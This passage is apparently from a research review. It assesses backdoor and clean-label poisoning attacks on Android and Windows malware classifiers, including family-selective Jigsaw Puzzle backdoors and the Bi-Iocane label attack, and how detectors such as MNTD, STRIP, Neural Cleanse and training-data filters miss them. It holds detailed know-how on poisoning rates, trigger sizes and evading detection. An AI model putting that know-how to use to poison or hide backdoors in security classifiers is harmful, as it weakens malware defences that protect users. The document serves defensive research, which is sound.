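The researchers ran a second comparison with triggers that an attacker could build into working apps. The universal attack was Severi and colleagues' blended attack, adapted to Android. MNTD with query tuning had an AUC of 0.862 against this attack, but only 0.514 to 0.524 against the selective backdoors for the same three families. Giving MNTD the exact set of 2,171 features the attacker could use did not improve detection, with AUCs between 0.476 and 0.515.

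### Was it the selectivity?

Yang and colleagues argue that a selective backdoor is hard to find because it changes the model's behaviour on only a small part of the malware class. This explanation is plausible, but their comparisons don't separate this effect from other possible causes.

The poisoning rates were very different. At 0.1% of the training set and with a 30-feature trigger, the universal attack on working apps had an ASR of only 34%. The researchers increased the ASR to 89% by raising the rate to 4%, about 4,000 apps, and the trigger to 80 features. They tested MNTD only on this version. The selective backdoors used 100 apps and triggers of 6 to 53 features. MNTD's AUC of 0.919 against the blended attack on Windows also came from a test with a 4% poisoning rate.

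Matching the attacks by strength makes sense for testing which one gives an attacker more protection for less risk, and the selective attack clearly does. But a universal backdoor made with 4,000 poisoned apps may be easier to detect than a selective one made with 100 simply because more apps were poisoned.

MNTD was also trained with more information about the universal attacks than about Jigsaw Puzzle. For the simple universal backdoor, its training triggers came from the same ranking of goodware features that the attacker used, so some may have been nearly identical to the real trigger. For the blended attack, they came from the 309 features available to that attacker. For Jigsaw Puzzle, they came from all 10,000 features or from the 2,171 usable ones. In an earlier version of their paper, Yang and colleagues report that MNTD performed badly on Jigsaw Puzzle when its training triggers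 used top goodware features, which is why they switched to random features. MNTD evidently depends on training with triggers similar to the attacker's.

Tian and colleagues' results are useful here because their backdoors were universal and used very few poisoned samples. The table combines their MNTD results with results for triggers that an attacker could build into real files.

| Test | Type of backdoor | Poisoned share of whole training set | Features available for the trigger | MNTD result |
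|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Windows | Universal | 4% | 35 | 0.919 |
| Tian and colleagues, Windows | Universal | 0.005% | 35 | 0.84 |
| Yang and colleagues, Android | Universal | 4% | 309 | 0.862 |
| Tian and colleagues, Android | Universal | 0.05% | more than 900 | 0.53 |
| Yang and colleagues, Android | Selective | 0.1% | 2,171 | 0.476–0.515 |

Tian and colleagues' two figures may be accuracies instead of AUCs. MNTD worked when the attacker had at most 309 features to choose from and failed when there were more than 900. It detected a universal backdoor made with 30 files on Windows, so a low poisoning rate doesn't always hide a backdoor. Backdoors that aren't selective can also evade MNTD, since it missed a universal one on Android. Five tests with different attacks and models can't establish why MNTD succeeds or fails, but the number of possible trigger features explains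 the results better than selectivity does. In a conference talk, Yang and colleagues listed the larger search space as one reason their attack evaded MNTD.

The more selective backdoors did not hide better in the main test. The Leadbolt trigger worked on 8.7% of other malware and the Tencentprotect trigger on 50%, yet the AUCs were almost the same. The barely selective Cussul backdoor also evaded MNTD, although the researchers give no AUC for it. They conclude that a backdoor can affect 50% to 60% of other malware and still be selective enough to hide. It is equally reasonable to conclude that selectivity mattered little, and that the backdoors evaded detection mainly because few apps were poisoned or because the triggers were unfamiliar.

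One result fits the selectivity explanation better. When the target was an SVM and the poisoning rate was 0.5% to 1%, MNTD with query tuning had AUCs of 0.457 for Mobisec, 0.551 for Leadbolt and 0.660 for Tencentprotect. Tencentprotect was the least selective of the three, affecting 56% of other malware. Mobisec and Leadbolt stayed near chance even though the attacker had poisoned five to ten times as many apps as usual, which suggests that a low poisoning rate isn't the whole explanation either.

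Testing MNTD on the Airpush backdoor in working apps could have separated the effect of selectivity from that of the low poisoning rate much more cleanly. That backdoor used 100 poisoned apps and worked on 99.2% of other malware, so it was in effect a universal backdoor at the low rate. If MNTD had missed it, selectivity could not have been the reason. The researchers tested only Mobisec, Leadbolt and Tencentprotect, which were among the six families whose backdoors stayed selective in working apps. They limited the test partly because MNTD is slow and needs separate training for each family.

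The reason MNTD misses the backdoor matters a great deal for designing a better defence. Scanning for one family at a time might work if selectivity hides the backdoor, but it could fail for the same reason as MNTD if the range of possible triggers hides it.

The same uncertainty affects another remedy that Yang and colleagues suggest, removing family-specific features so that all malware looks more alike to the classifier. The Cussul result suggests that this would make backdoors less selective but might not prevent them, since the Cussul trigger still worked on 92% of its own family. A defender would then face a backdoor closer to universal, and would benefit only if such backdoors are easier to detect at the same poisoning rate.

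### AUCs close to zero

In the hardest version of the attack, the attacker had 30% of the training data, designed the trigger on a different type of model from the target, and had to build it into working apps. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the triggers worked on 84% to 100% of the protected families' malware. The Mobisec trigger also worked on 81% of other malware, the Leadbolt trigger on 32% and the Tencentprotect trigger on 85%. Yang and colleagues found query tuning completely ineffective here, so they report only MNTD's AUCs without it, which were 0.117, 0.097 and 0.002.

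An AUC of 0.002 means that MNTD gave the clean model a higher suspicion score than the backdoored one in 99.8% of pairs. It separated the two groups almost perfectly but ranked them the wrong way round, so reversing every score would give an AUC of 0.998. The paper describes this as another successful evasion, but a detector that had learned nothing would have an AUC of about 0.5.

The AUC already compares clean models with backdoored ones, so reversing the scores improves the ranking of both groups together. The researchers say that the labels cannot be swapped in this case because that would affect the results on clean models, but this is mistaken with respect to the AUC.

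A better argument against reversing the scores is that a defender wouldn't know to do it. The defender's only labelled examples are the shadow models, and their scores presumably point in the usual direction. If the defender reversed the scores anyway, MNTD would start to miss backdoors that resemble the ones it was trained on. MNTD as designed therefore failed this test.

However, the test is poor evidence that the backdoor leaves only a small trace, because the backdoored models differed greatly from the clean ones in some way. A defender could try to exploit this by flagging any model that scores far above or below the range of known clean models. That would work only if the clean shadow models scored much like full-sized clean models, which is uncertain because the two kinds learn from different amounts of data. The separation could also come from some incidental difference in how the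 researchers trained the two groups of test models.

The results for Mobisec and Leadbolt varied between runs. Mobisec's mean AUC was 0.117, with a standard deviation of 0.234. If there were five runs, as in the other MNTD tests, this fits four AUCs near zero and one near 0.6. The Leadbolt figures have a similar pattern. Mobisec's mean therefore probably doesn't describe any individual run, and the reversal seems to have happened in most runs but not all.

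### STRIP and the wrong inputs

STRIP checks inputs while the classifier is in use. In an example from *STRIP*, a defender overlays a picture of a handwritten 8 with pictures of other digits. A normal model's predictions vary, but if the 8 carries a trigger for the label "7", a backdoored model keeps predicting 7. The defender measures this variation as entropy, which is zero when every prediction is the same, and flags inputs with low entropy. On images, the method missed fewer than 1% of triggered inputs overall while wrongly flagging 1% of clean ones. According to Abad and colleagues, it is the second most popular baseline for new defences.

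Malware classifiers are a difficult case for STRIP. The entropy of the predictions can reach 3.3 bits with ten digit classes, but only 1 bit with two classes. About nine in ten apps in the Android data are goodware, so a harmless app mixed with random others may well be classified as benign every time, even without a trigger. Yang and colleagues add that mixing two apps with few features each tends to produce combinations absent from the training data, which makes the predictions vary even when there is a trigger.

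STRIP's AUC fell from 0.80 against the simple universal backdoor to 0.486 for Mobisec, 0.396 for Leadbolt and 0.472 for Tencentprotect. When set to flag 15% of clean inputs, STRIP flagged 10% to 12% of the triggered ones, fewer than if it had flagged 15% of all inputs at random.

These figures are less damaging to STRIP than they look, because most of the triggered inputs it was tested on probably came from outside the protected family. The researchers used 2,000 triggered inputs, including both malware and goodware, but the whole dataset contains only 48 apps from Mobisec, 142 from Tencentprotect and 210 from Leadbolt. Unless the same apps appeared many times, the protected family made up at most about a tenth of the inputs.

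A selective backdoor has no effect on most of those inputs, because triggered goodware is benign anyway and the model still catches much of the other triggered malware. STRIP detects a trigger by its effect, so it can't be expected to flag inputs on which the trigger has none, and missing them does a company no harm. The company would want to know how often STRIP flags triggered malware from the protected family, which the AUCs hardly measure.

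STRIP might also fail on apps from the protected family. A selective trigger needs the family's own features to work, and mixing an app with others could obscure those features, making the predictions vary as they do for clean apps. *STRIP* explicitly focuses on triggers that work on any input. Confirming this prediction would require a test limited to the protected family.

### Activation Clustering and Neural Cleanse

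Yang and colleagues applied Activation Clustering to clean and poisoned models for three families. The table shows the size of the smaller cluster and the silhouette score, which is higher when the clusters are more distinct.

| Protected family | Benign class, clean model | Benign class, poisoned model | Malware class, clean model | Malware class, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 43%, 0.11 | 30%, 0.13 | 4%, 0.36 | 4%, 0.34 |
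| Leadbolt | 31%, 0.13 | 26%, 0.11 | 4%, 0.34 | 4%, 0.34 |
| Tencentprotect | 32%, 0.12 | 44%, 0.11 | 4%, 0.35 | 4%, 0.34 |

The method's usual size rule treats a class as poisoned if its smaller cluster has less than 35% of the samples. This rule flags the benign class in two of the three clean models and two of the three poisoned models. It also flags the malware class every time, although that class contains no poison. The silhouette scores are no more helpful.

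Deleting the smaller benign cluster would be a bad idea even if it contained every poisoned app. It holds at least 26% of the goodware in the poisoned models, about 23,000 apps, of which no more than 100 could be poisoned. Deleting it would remove at most about 4 times as many poisoned apps as deleting the same amount of goodware at random.

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class and treats an unusually small one as a sign of a backdoor. Two classes are too few to judge whether a trigger is unusually small, so Yang and colleagues instead compared trigger sizes between clean and poisoned models.

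For the benign class, the search reconstructed triggers of 21 features on every clean model and of 28, 20 and 22 features on the poisoned ones. For the malware class, the triggers had 6 or 7 features on clean models and 6 to 8 on poisoned ones. All of them worked more than 99% of the time. The clean models already had shortcuts of about 21 features, about as large as the real triggers (18 to 23 features), so a backdoor of that size doesn't stand out. A defender judging by size alone would also have suspected the wrong class, since the triggers for malware were smaller.

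Yang and colleagues suggest that Activation Clustering failed partly because selectivity reduces the difference between clean and poisoned apps inside the network. Their supplementary results for these two methods don't include a universal backdoor, so they can't support that explanation. Tian and colleagues' universal backdoor on Android, also made with 100 poisoned apps, evaded both methods. The low poisoning rate, the correct labels and the nature of the data seem to be enough to defeat these methods without selectivity.

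### How many of the 100 poisoned apps would a filter find?

No published study appears to show how well family-selective backdoors are detected. Yang and colleagues did not run isolation forest or Spectral Signatures, and their Activation Clustering results don't include the number of poisoned apps in each cluster, so their study provides no poison recall for a family-selective backdoor. Utomo and colleagues later measured recall for isolation forest, but against universal backdoors on Windows. *PBP* (2024) uses a Jigsaw Puzzle backdoor for the Kuguo family, but to test a method that repairs trained models without finding the poisoned apps.

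The closest evidence comes from universal attacks on Android. Isolation forest found none of the poisoned apps in the Drebin tests by Severi and colleagues, or in those by Tian and colleagues on uncompressed data. A filter that examines only training apps cannot directly distinguish a selective backdoor from a universal one, because the poison in both cases is goodware with some added features. Detection by such a filter depends on how many features the trigger has and how unusual they are.

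Rough arithmetic suggests Spectral Signatures would fail if applied directly to the features. Adding a trigger of 20 yes/no features moves the poisoned apps' average by at most 1 on each feature, so the squared shift is at most 20. With 100 poisoned apps among 90,000, this adds at most about 0.02 to the variance in the direction of the shift. An ordinary feature present in 3% of goodware has a variance of about 0.03, so the direction of greatest variation would almost certainly reflect natural variation among apps rather than the trigger. The result could differ in a network's internal representation, where the trigger may have a larger effect.

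Isolation forest would also work poorly without a way to narrow down the features. If every feature varied in the sample, a path of eight random cuts through 10,000 features would have a 1.6% chance of using at least one of 20 trigger features. For the 147-feature Adwo trigger in working apps, the chance would be about 11%.

A much simpler check, counting each app's features, might catch the Adwo trigger. Harmless apps in the dataset have about 50 features on average and never more than 182. Every app poisoned with the Adwo trigger has at least 147, so these apps would rank near the top by feature count. The same check would be useless against the Leadbolt trigger, which adds at most six features. If counting works this way, the easiest backdoors to filter out are those with large triggers, which had mostly stopped being selective, and the most selective backdoors would be the hardest for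 an outlier filter to detect.

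## Would checking one malware family at a time expose the backdoor?

A defender who suspects a family-selective backdoor can check each family separately by measuring how much of the family's ordinary malware the retrained model still detects, running an outlier filter on the family's training files, or searching for a trigger that works on that family and not on others. Only the trigger search looks for something that a selective backdoor must have, and nobody seems to have tried it on a malware classifier.

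### Testing each family's ordinary malware

Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, tried a per-family accuracy check on EMBER. They set aside 20 files from each of the 234 families that had at least 100 files, and measured how many the model detected before and after retraining. The check raised an alarm if a family's detection rate fell by more than 20 percentage points (at least five more missed files).

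The check was meant to catch an attack with no trigger, in which altered goodware in the training set makes the model misclassify a whole family's unmodified malware. With 1% of the training set poisoned, LightGBM's detection rate for the targeted family fell from 95% to 47% on average. The check caught 99.2% of these attacks on LightGBM and 98.8% on a neural network. Its false positive rate is unclear, because the paper reports 0.01% and 0.02% in its results table but 0.5% and 1% in its text. With 234 families to check, the text's figures would mean one or two false alarms at every retraining, while the table's would mean one every 20 to 40 retrainings.

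Checking one family at a time is useful because filters are weak against poisoning that has no trigger. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) studied such attacks on images, text and tabular data. They used 126 poisoned images to raise the error rate on one group of pictures in CIFAR-10 to 74%, while accuracy on the rest hardly changed. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures gave limited protection. The researchers also proved that, under some assumptions, no defence can stop these attacks on models that decide from nearby training examples. They suggested that a validation set carefully annotated by group could reveal the damage.

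A backdoor does no such damage until someone uses the trigger. In Yang and colleagues' feature-space tests of Jigsaw Puzzle, the poisoned models had F1 scores between 0.912 and 0.928 on clean apps, and the clean model scored 0.926. These overall scores are weak evidence about any one family, since missing all 16 or so Mobisec test apps would lower F1 by only about 0.002. F1 fell most with the backdoor for Kuguo, the biggest of the ten families. Even if every extra error were a missed Kuguo app, the extra misses would be only about 13% of the family's test apps, too few to set off an alarm that requires a 20-point drop.

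When Shapira and colleagues applied their check to an attack with a trigger, it caught 0.02% of cases on LightGBM. Lowering the threshold to five points raised the detection rate to 73% and the false positive rate to 70%, so the check was hardly better than chance. With 20 files per family, two extra misses exceed the five-point threshold, and retraining alone probably causes that many quite often.

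Many families are also too small to test this way. In the Android data, the 387 families outside the 13 largest average fewer than ten apps each.

### Filtering within a family

Clean-label poison is all in the benign class, so an outlier filter run on one malware family's training files would find none of it. Every file it discarded would be genuine malware that the model needs in order to recognise the family.

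A defender could instead search the benign class for apps that resemble the family. That might help against attackers who deliberately poison goodware similar to the malware they want to protect. Yang and colleagues randomly picked which goodware to poison, so their poisoned apps may not resemble the protected family.

### Searching for a family's trigger

Yang and colleagues suggest that a defender could take one family at a time and search exhaustively for a backdoor that protects it. The search would look for a small set of features that makes the classifier pass nearly all of that family's malware as benign but still detect other malware. If it succeeded, the defender would know which family the attacker had chosen and could look for goodware carrying the same features. Yang and colleagues did not test the idea.

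The shortcuts Neural Cleanse found in clean Android models would work on nearly every family, so a search for a backdoor targeting one family has to reject triggers that also work on the others. Even then, it may find features that happen to work on just one family in a model that was never poisoned.

Image classifiers have the same problem. In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) looked for triggers that make a model label one particular class as another. An exhaustive search mistook natural features for triggers, and they put its accuracy at only 57%. Their method reached about 90%, partly because it also searched in the opposite direction. A small change should turn either of two similar classes into the other, whereas a backdoor should work in only one direction.

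This test probably wouldn't transfer to the Android classifier, because Neural Cleanse always turned goodware into malware more easily than the reverse, whether or not the model had a backdoor.

#### Cost and false alarms

How long the check takes depends on the method. The exhaustive search took more than 30,000 seconds per model on classifiers with up to a few dozen classes, and two weeks per model on one with 1,000. Checking 400 malware families would take 400 searches, not far from the 506 needed to cover every ordered pair of classes in a 23-class classifier. Each search should be much faster on a small Android network, though, so the total time might be manageable.

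MNTD would take far more computation, because a per-family version would presumably need shadow models with backdoors that protect that family. Training 2,304 backdoored models for each of 400 families would mean 921,600 models, even if every family shared the same clean models. At one minute each, that would take one computer 640 days. Covering only the 13 largest families would take about three weeks, but it would leave out Mobisec, Leadbolt and Tencentprotect, the three families in the published MNTD tests.

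Testing 400 families also increases the number of false alarms. If each test wrongly raises an alarm 1% of the time, a clean model will trigger four false alarms on average. Assuming the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 98%. If the model did have a backdoor and the scan found it, the true alarm would be one of about five.

To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, each test could raise one only about once in 7,800 times. Measuring such a low rate would take thousands of known clean models, but Yang and colleagues tested MNTD on 256.

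#### How an attacker could respond

Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker could divide a family into sub-families and give each its own backdoor. A search for one trigger that works on the whole family might then find nothing. The defender could divide the families too, but splitting each into five would mean 2,000 tests and about 20 false alarms at the same error rate. Each test would also include fewer apps, making it easier to find a set of features that works on all of them by chance.

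Splitting a family also has drawbacks for the attacker. Five backdoors made with 100 apps each would need 500 poisoned apps, which gives a filter more to find. A selective trigger also depends on differences between the protected malware and everything else. Sub-families of one family presumably have a lot in common, so a trigger meant for one may work on the others, and a search of the whole family could then still find it. Yang and colleagues tried splitting large families for a different reason, to make triggers in working apps more selective, but another adjustment worked better.

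Their other objection is that an attacker may give up on malware that antivirus products already detect and protect only new variants. The defender would then have no samples of the protected variants to search with. Old samples might still help somewhat, because triggers designed on apps from 2015 and 2016 often worked on variants from later years, so a trigger for new variants may also work on old ones. The attacker can reduce that chance by making the new variants differ more from the old ones.

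### Removing what makes a family distinctive

Yang and colleagues didn't measure what it would cost to remove family-specific features, the other remedy they suggest.

The nearest evidence comes from subspace compression, which merges rare feature values. Its first version slightly raised the false positive rate on Windows files. *Density Boosts Everything* (Tian, Kong and colleagues, 2025) combined a newer version with a change to training. With 1% of the benign class poisoned, the combination cut the attack success rate of a universal backdoor from 99.99% to 23.7%, while F1 on clean files rose from 99.3% to 99.5%.

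Removing family-specific features would probably reduce detection more than removing rare values. A rare value is of little use for classifying most files, but a family-specific feature may be common. Kuguo alone makes up about 19% of the Android malware, so a filter for rare values would not remove a feature that all its apps share. The model may also use that feature to recognise Kuguo, so removing it could cause the model to miss some of the family's malware even without a backdoor.

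### Protecting a single file

Shapira and colleagues concluded that attackers would stop targeting families and protect single files instead, because a simple accuracy check exposes family-level attacks. In their attack, the attacker poisons the training data with goodware similar to one malicious file, adding a trigger to the goodware but keeping its correct label. The attacker then puts the same trigger into the malicious file. The researchers tested 100 files from each of the 234 families, 23,400 in all.

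The attack had to poison an average of 8.7% of the training set to stop LightGBM from detecting the chosen file, and 7.5% to stop the neural network. That is about 52,000 and 45,000 of the 600,000 training files. Poisoning about 4% of the set halved the detection rate. Accuracy on clean files fell by less than one percentage point, so the attack was hard to notice from the model's performance. However, an attacker would have to get hundreds of times as many files into the training set as the 100 apps used for Jigsaw Puzzle.

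The backdoor also may not have been specific to one file. Other members of the family stayed detectable because they didn't carry the trigger, but the same would be true with a universal backdoor. The study doesn't report what happened when unrelated malware carried the trigger. In a separate test with 8% of the training set poisoned, several WannaCry ransomware files with the trigger all evaded detection. The attack may be closer to a universal backdoor used sparingly than to a more selective version of Jigsaw Puzzle.

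Besides the accuracy check, Shapira and colleagues tested two detectors for malware carrying the trigger. An autoencoder trained on clean goodware flags files that it reconstructs badly. An out-of-distribution detector flags files for which the neural network's predictions are unusually uncertain.

| Detector | Triggered malware flagged | Clean files flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, strict threshold | 15.7% | 1.3% | 12 |
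| Autoencoder, looser threshold | 20.9% | 12.8% | 1.6 |
| Out-of-distribution | 57.3% | 20% | 2.9 |
| Out-of-distribution | 29.8% | 10% | 3.0 |
| Out-of-distribution | 8.1% | 5% | 1.6 |
| Out-of-distribution | 0.02% | 1% | 0.02 |

They consider the out-of-distribution detector the most promising. It catches more when it can flag 10% or more of clean files, but no antivirus product could do that. When about 1% of clean files were flagged, the autoencoder caught 16% of the triggered malware and the other detector caught almost none.

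### Choosing a batch of files, without a trigger

Bi-Iocane, an attack by a different team, also protects files that the attacker has picked in advance. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made slightly altered copies of malicious files. Antivirus scanners labelled the copies benign, although a classifier would barely distinguish them from the originals. After training on the copies, the classifier also labels the originals benign. Bi-Iocane isn't a backdoor because it uses no trigger, and the poisoned files, which are valid Windows programs, have false labels. The same method can make a classifier flag chosen harmless programs as malicious.

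This only partly weakens the assumption that attackers can't control labels. The researchers fooled all 13 antivirus engines in their laboratory. On VirusTotal, altering 30 malicious files reduced the average number of engines that detected each one from 52 to 29, which is still far too many for a benign label. Attacks on harmless programs were more realistic, since the altered copies went from no detections to about 26 detections.

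The main tests used eight classifiers and 60 targets, 30 malicious and 30 harmless. The researchers describe the largest attack as poisoning 0.06% of the training set per target. That is about 100 files per target, and 3.7% of the training set for all 60 combined. In these tests, ASR is the share of targets that the classifier misclassifies.

Five of the six defences were filters that removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. The sixth, partition-based training, trained a model on each of five parts of the data and combined the models. The table shows the average ASR over the eight classifiers, with labels either from Microsoft Defender alone or from all 13 engines.

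| Defence | ASR, Defender labels | ASR, 13-engine labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 92.1% |
| Spectral Signatures | 93.1% | 86.7% |
| Sphere/slab filtering | 90.4% | 86.2% |
| Beatrix | 88.8% | 83.1% |
| Loss-based filtering | 88.5% | 82.1% |
| SCAn | 92.5% | 84.3% |
| Partition-based training | 88.9% | 86.4% |

(Averaging the paper's results for the individual classifiers gives slightly different figures after the defences, by up to two percentage points.)

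None of the defences stopped the attack, but the filters may have found more poison than these rates suggest. Without any defence, 25 to 50 poisoned files per target were enough for an ASR of 82% to 83% under the 13-engine labels. A filter could therefore have removed at least half of the poison without changing the ASR much. The study doesn't report poison recall, so it's impossible to tell whether any did. The filters' budget was large enough to remove all the poison, which made up slightly less than 4% of the training set and was presumably split about evenly between the classes.

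The best result came from loss-based filtering with IMCFN, a classifier that treats a file's bytes as an image. With the 13-engine labels, the ASR fell from 100% to 55%. Five poisoned files per target had been enough to produce an ASR of 85% on this classifier, so the filter probably removed nearly all of the poison. With Microsoft Defender's labels, the same combination left the ASR at 88%. On MalGraph, which analyses the structure of a program's code, SCAn lowered the ASR from 90% to 67% with the 13-engine labels, but only from 98% to 85% with Defender's.

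Testing ordinary malware is more likely to expose Bi-Iocane than a backdoor, because Bi-Iocane makes the classifier misclassify the original files. A sample of 20 files per family could easily miss a few chosen targets, and clean F1 fell by at most 0.15 percentage points on average. But a company that kept every malicious file it had detected could run the new model on all of them and see which now pass. It could also search its goodware for near-copies of that malware. The Bi-Iocane paper recommends limiting the number or weight of very similar files in the training set, but it doesn't test how much this would help.

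## Do defences built for malware classifiers do better?

Most of the defences described so far come from image recognition or general anomaly detection. A few research groups have instead designed defences for the conditions under which companies train malware classifiers, including clean-label poisoning and a low tolerance for false alarms. These defences do better than outlier filters against some universal backdoors, but there is little evidence on how well they work against small and family-selective ones.

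The table compares three of these defences. The first, from Severi and colleagues, filters training files. Two members of that team also designed the rare-value, neutral-value and blended attacks. The second, which Yudin, Reddy and colleagues describe in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2024), tests incoming files. The third, *PBP*, repairs a model after training. The ASRs are for the lowest poisoning rate that each team tried on malware.

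| Defence | Trusted clean data needed | Lowest poisoning rate on malware | ASR before / after | Family-selective backdoor tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues (filter) | None | 0.5% | 25% / 6% (rare- and neutral-value), 4% / 1% (blended) | No |
| Yudin and colleagues (input test) | Enough to set a threshold | 2% | 59–73% / not reported | No |
| *PBP* (repair) | 1% to 10% of the training set | 0.5% | 99% / 18% (Windows), 83% / 4% (Android) | One family |

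None of the three teams ran an attack designed to beat its own defence. Their lowest rate on malware, 0.5%, is five times the default for Jigsaw Puzzle. (Subspace compression, which Tian and colleagues did try against a few dozen poisoned files, is also specific to malware data.)

### Removing files on which models disagree

Nested training was the only earlier backdoor defence for security data that Severi and colleagues knew of. The defender trains many models, each on a different subset of the training set, and compares their predictions for each file. In *Poisoning attacks on machine learning models in cyber systems and mitigation strategies*, Izmailov, Venkatesan and colleagues (2022) use disagreement among the models to decide whether to keep or remove each file.

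On EMBER, nested training raised the detection of triggered malware from 3.4% to 93.2% after a clean-label attack. However, it also raised detection of the same kind of malware from 3.6% to 93.2% when the training data was clean, so removing poison can't explain that improvement. Nested training may make a classifier harder to evade in general, which is useful but doesn't show that it finds poisoned files.

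Accounts also differ on how much nested training degrades the model. Izmailov and colleagues report a very limited loss of performance, while Severi and colleagues write that it degrades the model and takes a lot of computation. Izmailov, De Lucia and Oprea co-wrote both papers.

Disagreement between models is probably a weak signal when the poison is ordinary goodware. Such a file looks harmless, so models will classify it as benign whether or not they have learned the trigger. Most of the randomly chosen apps poisoned for Jigsaw Puzzle would presumably cause little disagreement.

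### Adding goodware one group at a time

Severi and colleagues rely on the fact that clean-label poisoning leaves the malware in the training set untouched. They also expect poisoned files to sit close together if the defender looks only at the features in the trigger. Their filter has five steps:

1. Fit a decision tree to the data and keep only the features it finds most useful, 16 out of 2,351 for Windows files.
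2. Group the goodware by these features using OPTICS, a density-based clustering method like HDBSCAN.
3. Assume that the largest cluster is clean, and train a model on that cluster and all the malware.
4. Measure the model's average loss (a measure of its error) on each remaining cluster. Add the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss to the training data, retrain the model and repeat.
5. Stop when 80% of the clusters are in the training data, and discard the rest.

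As a model trains on more clean goodware, its loss falls on most clusters of clean goodware it has not trained on, but falls much less on poisoned files. In one experiment on botnet traffic, with about 700 clusters, the model had a high loss on the poisoned cluster. Adding another high-loss cluster to the training data barely changed that loss, which fell only when the model trained on the poisoned cluster itself.

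The filter needs no trusted files, which is an advantage because experts have to check malware data by hand. Severi and colleagues contrast it with Selective Amnesia, which makes a neural network forget what it has learned and then reteaches it from clean data. On botnet traffic, a clean set equal to 1% of the training data did not stop the backdoor. With 5%, the attack success rate fell from about 65% to 30%, and even 10% did not remove the backdoor completely.

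### Results on Windows files

The Windows tests trained a LightGBM classifier on 60,000 files, a random tenth of EMBER's labelled training data. If the poisoning rates are shares of the whole training set, as they were in the original attacks, the lowest rate corresponds to 300 poisoned files.

Severi and colleagues also tried a different final step. The defender looks for clusters on which the loss drops unusually sharply once the model has trained on them, instead of discarding the last 20% of clusters. The table gives the ASR for both versions, averaged over two runs of each attack.

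| Poisoning rate | Rare- and neutral-value: no defence | Fixed 80% cut-off | Loss-drop test | Blended: no defence | Loss-drop test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24.5% | 6.2% | 5.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 34.3% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 9.1% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 59.4% | 21.0% | 6.4% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 98.7% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 49.0% | 1.5% |

The new filter's main advance is against the blended attack, where it cut the ASR from 49% to 1.5% at the highest poisoning rate. Isolation forest had hardly changed the ASR for this attack in the original tests on LightGBM. Against the rare-value and neutral-value attacks, isolation forest did better, leaving an ASR of 0.8%. This comparison is rough because the training sets and poisoning rates differ.

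With the loss-drop test, the attack success rate for the rare-value and neutral-value attacks stays at 6% to 7% whether the attacker poisons 0.5% or 4% of the data. If poisoned samples that the test missed were responsible, the success rate would probably rise with the poisoning rate. Some malware carrying the trigger may instead get past even a model trained on clean data.

Models trained on the filtered data wrongly flagged 2.0% to 2.4% of goodware. Severi and colleagues tried to lower this rate by "patching" suspicious files, overwriting their most important features with values from the accepted data instead of discarding the files. The false positive rate was then 1.6% to 1.8%, but patching often failed to stop the backdoor and sometimes made it more effective. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the blended attack's success rate rose from 3.9% to 19.9%.

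Severi and colleagues chart the share of poison that remains in the accepted data on EMBER but don't report how many clean files the filter discards, so how much better it does than random removal can't be calculated. The 20% cut-off doesn't give the number of discarded files, because it applies to clusters, and the discarded clusters may be much smaller than average.

### Botnet traffic at 0.1%

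The study gives exact figures for poison recall only on CTU-13, a network traffic dataset that includes botnet traffic. The lowest poisoning rate tested there was 0.1%, or about 143 samples. All the figures below are averages over ten runs with the fixed 80% cut-off.

| Model and trigger | Poison recall at 0.1% | Poison recall at 0.5% to 5% | F1 after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting, plain trigger | 100% | 97.3% to 99.99% | 86% to 97% |
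| Gradient boosting, trigger imitating normal traffic | 69% | 35% to 62% | 89% to 93% |
| Neural network, plain trigger | 89% | 68% to 88% | 46% to 65% |

With gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, the filter removed all the plain poison at the lowest rate, and the ASR fell from 51% to zero. This suggests that a low poisoning rate alone doesn't defeat the filter. It scores each cluster by its average loss, so a small cluster can look as suspicious as a large one.

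The results in the other two rows are less encouraging. When the trigger imitated normal traffic, between 31% and 65% of the poison remained. The neural network's F1 score fell to 65% at best, so low that few companies would deploy it.

The loss-drop test did better than the fixed cut-off on Windows files but much worse here. With gradient boosting and the plain trigger, it left an ASR of 30% to 53% at poisoning rates of 0.5% and above, while the fixed cut-off left at most 6.5%. A defender would have to choose between the two without knowing where the poison was. A later, shorter version of the paper by Severi and colleagues reports only the network-traffic experiments and omits the loss-drop test.

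### Would the filter find Jigsaw Puzzle?

Nobody has run this filter on a family-selective backdoor, but it may miss one. The decision tree has to keep the trigger features, and choosing influential features on Android could discard them, as it could with isolation forest. The poisoned apps would then be spread among ordinary clusters.

The filter also works only if a clean model has a high loss on the poisoned files. If the model still classifies apps with a small trigger such as Leadbolt's as goodware, their loss will be low, and the filter will add them to the training data early.

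The defence is more likely to work against the 30-file attack on Windows. A decision tree would probably keep some of the attack's trigger features, and a clean model should have a high loss on the poisoned programs because they fitted the benign class poorly. The filter might still have to catch all 30 files to stop the attack.

### Telling a trigger from a new kind of program

When companies retrain a classifier, they most need files that are unlike their old training data, because files change over time (concept drift). A filter that removes unusual files may remove these, and tests on a fixed dataset miss this problem.

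Yudin and colleagues try to separate the two kinds of unusual file. They assume the model already has a backdoor and test each input that reaches it. They replace some of the input's most important features with values from another sample and record how much the model's malware score changes. They repeat this many times, replacing more features at each stage. Destroying a trigger should often reverse the model's classification, so the score should change most for inputs with a trigger.

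The clearest results come from network traffic, with 5% of the benign class poisoned. Yudin and colleagues kept only the eight models on which the attack succeeded more than 75% of the time. For one of them, they left Gmail traffic out of the training data to represent concept drift. After the test replaced 100 features, the average change was about 225% for inputs with a trigger, 150% for Gmail and 25% to 75% for familiar kinds of traffic.

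Individual inputs may overlap even though these averages are well separated. The best detection threshold across all the models was a change of about 140% to 160%, which is close to the average for harmless Gmail traffic. A company using that threshold might flag a lot of Gmail.

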